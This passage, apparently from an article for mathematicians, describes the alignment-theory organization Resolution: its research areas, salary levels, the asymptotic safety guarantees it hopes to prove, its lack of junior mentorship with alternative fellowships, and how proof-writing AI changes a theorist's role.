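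To keep some of the advantages of small teams, Resolution divides its research among a handful of directors, who report to Irving. Each has substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring of one area. The founders listed five areas they might cover:

- Scalable oversight, including debate and the complexity theory behind it.
- Learning theory, which includes SLT and other theories of deep learning.
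- Heuristic arguments, which try to explain or estimate a model's behaviour from its internal workings, including very unlikely behaviour.
- Game theory, including the design of rules that give self-interested players good incentives.
- Personas, the relatively simple patterns that seem to underlie a model's varied behaviour.

SLT was the basis of nearly everything Timaeus did, but at Resolution it is one part of one area. An algebraic geometer still has an obvious place there, working under or with Murfet, and so does a complexity theorist or game theorist, who would have had little to do at Timaeus. Since directors control hiring, it would help a candidate to know who runs the relevant area and how they manage people. Some directors may still be learning to manage. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a page for prospective trainees, suggests a project to write a management guide for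 researchers who are new to leading teams.

### Vacancies and pay

Simplify counted five open jobs at Resolution in November 2026. One was probably the general post in Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist*, which covers scalable oversight, learning theory and complexity theory and is open to people in Berkeley, London or elsewhere. The same page lists a vacancy in Berkeley for a Lean engineer, who would presumably work on computer-checked proofs.

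Resolution sets salaries by level. The remote figures below come from the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer*, and the descriptions come from Resolution's September advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. Both list the same in-person salaries, so the scale probably applies to mathematicians too.

| Level | In person | Remote | Expected of a research scientist |
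|---|---|---|---|
| L3 | $236,000 | $141,000 | Runs well-defined projects from start to finish |
| L4 | $346,000 | $208,000 | The same, with more experience or scope |
| L5 | $451,000 | $270,000 | Leads a larger and less clearly defined area |
| L6 | $670,000 | $402,000 | Exceptional candidates |
| L7 | $930,000 | $738,000 | Exceptional candidates |

Resolution's lowest in-person salary is 18% above the most that Timaeus offered researchers in April, including the location bonus. Remote staff gain less, because at the first four levels they earn about 60% of the in-person salary. L3 remote pay is within Timaeus's old range. The L7 remote salary is listed at 79% of the in-person salary, which may be a mistake. Resolution considers remote engineers only in exceptional cases, so a mathematician in Melbourne may not be able to get a remote post.

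Other employers of theorists also pay well. A listing on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board shows pay of $150,000 to $400,000 for researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a smaller theory group in Berkeley. Resolution says it won't match the equity that AI companies give their staff.

### The mathematics Resolution wants

Applicants for the advertised philosophy job can have a doctorate in mathematics, among other subjects, or a record of rigorous research instead. The research plan gives a better idea of what a mathematician there would prove. One of its aims is an asymptotic guarantee, a theorem about what a training method does in the limit. Such a theorem might state that for some acceptable risk δ there is a number N such that, with more than N training examples, the chance of unsafe behaviour is below δ.

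Resolution says that guarantees like this exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms, but that none exist for neural networks and it doesn't expect to prove one. Instead, it plans to make assumptions about the training process, prove a guarantee from them, and then try to bring real training closer to the assumptions. This approach could fail if the assumptions never hold closely enough or if N is larger than any possible training run. A theorist would therefore need to know enough about machine learning to choose assumptions that engineers can approximate, and would ideally also bound N.

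The other aim is a better scientific understanding of deep learning, which is closer to what Timaeus did. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of a surprise that a theory of deep learning should predict. In about 2022, he worked at DeepMind on Sparrow, a model trained mainly to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. After the team also trained it on some poetry, it still answered questions acceptably but would write racist poems. Nobody yet has a theory that would have predicted this failure from Sparrow's training data.

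### People who still need a mentor

Resolution does not recruit people who need substantial mentorship. The philosophy advertisement says that senior scientists may mentor junior colleagues, but even scientists at L3 on the pay scale must be able to run a project by themselves. The people Timaeus hired as assistants in 2023 would probably not have qualified.

Resolution acknowledges that this may reduce the opportunities for people early in their careers, and that the loss would matter to research as well as to them. Its argument is that automation makes new ideas more valuable, and that healthy sciences have tended to get a steady supply of new ideas from contact between generations. It asked readers how the field could create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas. It also proposed several remedies:

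- It is talking to other organizations that concentrate on training alignment theorists, and wants close relations with them.
- It will usually publish openly and quickly, after checking whether a result could be misused, so that outsiders can build on its work.
- It hopes to share its automation tools, though security requirements may limit this.
- It may give grants to others, and will encourage funders to support smaller groups.

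The $108 million includes a small budget for outside research and shared infrastructure, which can fund the grants. That budget could pay for a few postdoc-like posts, but Resolution hasn't said how much of it will go to junior researchers. Open publication helps people who can already read the papers and find a research problem in them. None of the remedies replaces regular meetings with someone like Murfet, which Timaeus's assistants had and Resolution has decided not to offer.

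Other organizations now provide some of this. In autumn 2026 Iliad advertised a fellowship in Berkeley for people with a background in mathematics or a related field. According to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Fellowship (Fall 2026)*, fellows get $6,000 a month and help from established mentors, and finish with a research proposal they can use to seek further funding. The stipend comes to $72,000 a year, less than a third of Resolution's lowest in-person salary, and the fellowship doesn't guarantee a job afterwards.

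A new residency at MATS is closer to a postdoc, supporting researchers for six to 24 months while they pursue an ambitious agenda of their own. A new graduate could use the fellowship to develop an agenda and the residency to carry it out, then apply to Resolution with a record of independent work. But each step is competitive, and together they could take two or three years, which may be too slow if superintelligence arrives as soon as Resolution fears.

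Established mathematicians have more choices. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Research Fellows Program for tenured academics was still listed under Timaeus's name on the opportunities board months after the merger. MATS suggests "launching or revamping" Resolution's fellows programme as a project for a trainee, so the programme's form was probably still unsettled.

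### What proof-writing AI changes for a theorist

Shortly before Resolution launched, AI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be one unit apart. AI has become considerably better at mathematics since. A theorist who joins Resolution now can expect AI to produce many of the proofs, so the role depends on the theorist's other work.

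Resolution's founders suggest that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions. In debate, for example, someone could define an honest debater as one who can find any flaw in an opponent's argument, and then prove that honesty wins. The proof might be correct, but Barnes's experiments show that real debaters don't fit the definition. A more useful definition would limit what a debater can find, but the theorem would then be harder to prove or might be false. AI can try to prove either version, while the theorist notices that the first ignores the flaws real debaters miss.

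Lean doesn't solve this problem, because it can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions describe a real system. For instance, a Lean proof of the convergence theorems for SGLD would be little help in judging the short runs that Timaeus used on language models. Resolution expects its theories to be simplified even when the proofs are formal, so it also plans to test them by experiment.

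The founders expect that people and AI will at first build up a large body of work together, much as programmers do with coding assistants, rather than that AI will be given a list of well-defined problems to solve, as in the work on the Erdős conjecture. A theorist could try several definitions in the time it once took to prove one theorem, and drop the unproductive ones. This favours mathematicians who know which questions are worth asking, and is least favourable to those whose main strength is completing long technical proofs of statements someone else has chosen.

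Some mathematicians may find work in formalization. Besides a Lean engineer, Resolution wants research engineers to work on tools that translate ordinary proofs into a form a computer can check. Theorists at Resolution may also gain an advantage over colleagues at universities if AI companies restrict their best models to organizations with strong security, since mathematicians without access would have to do the same work with weaker tools.
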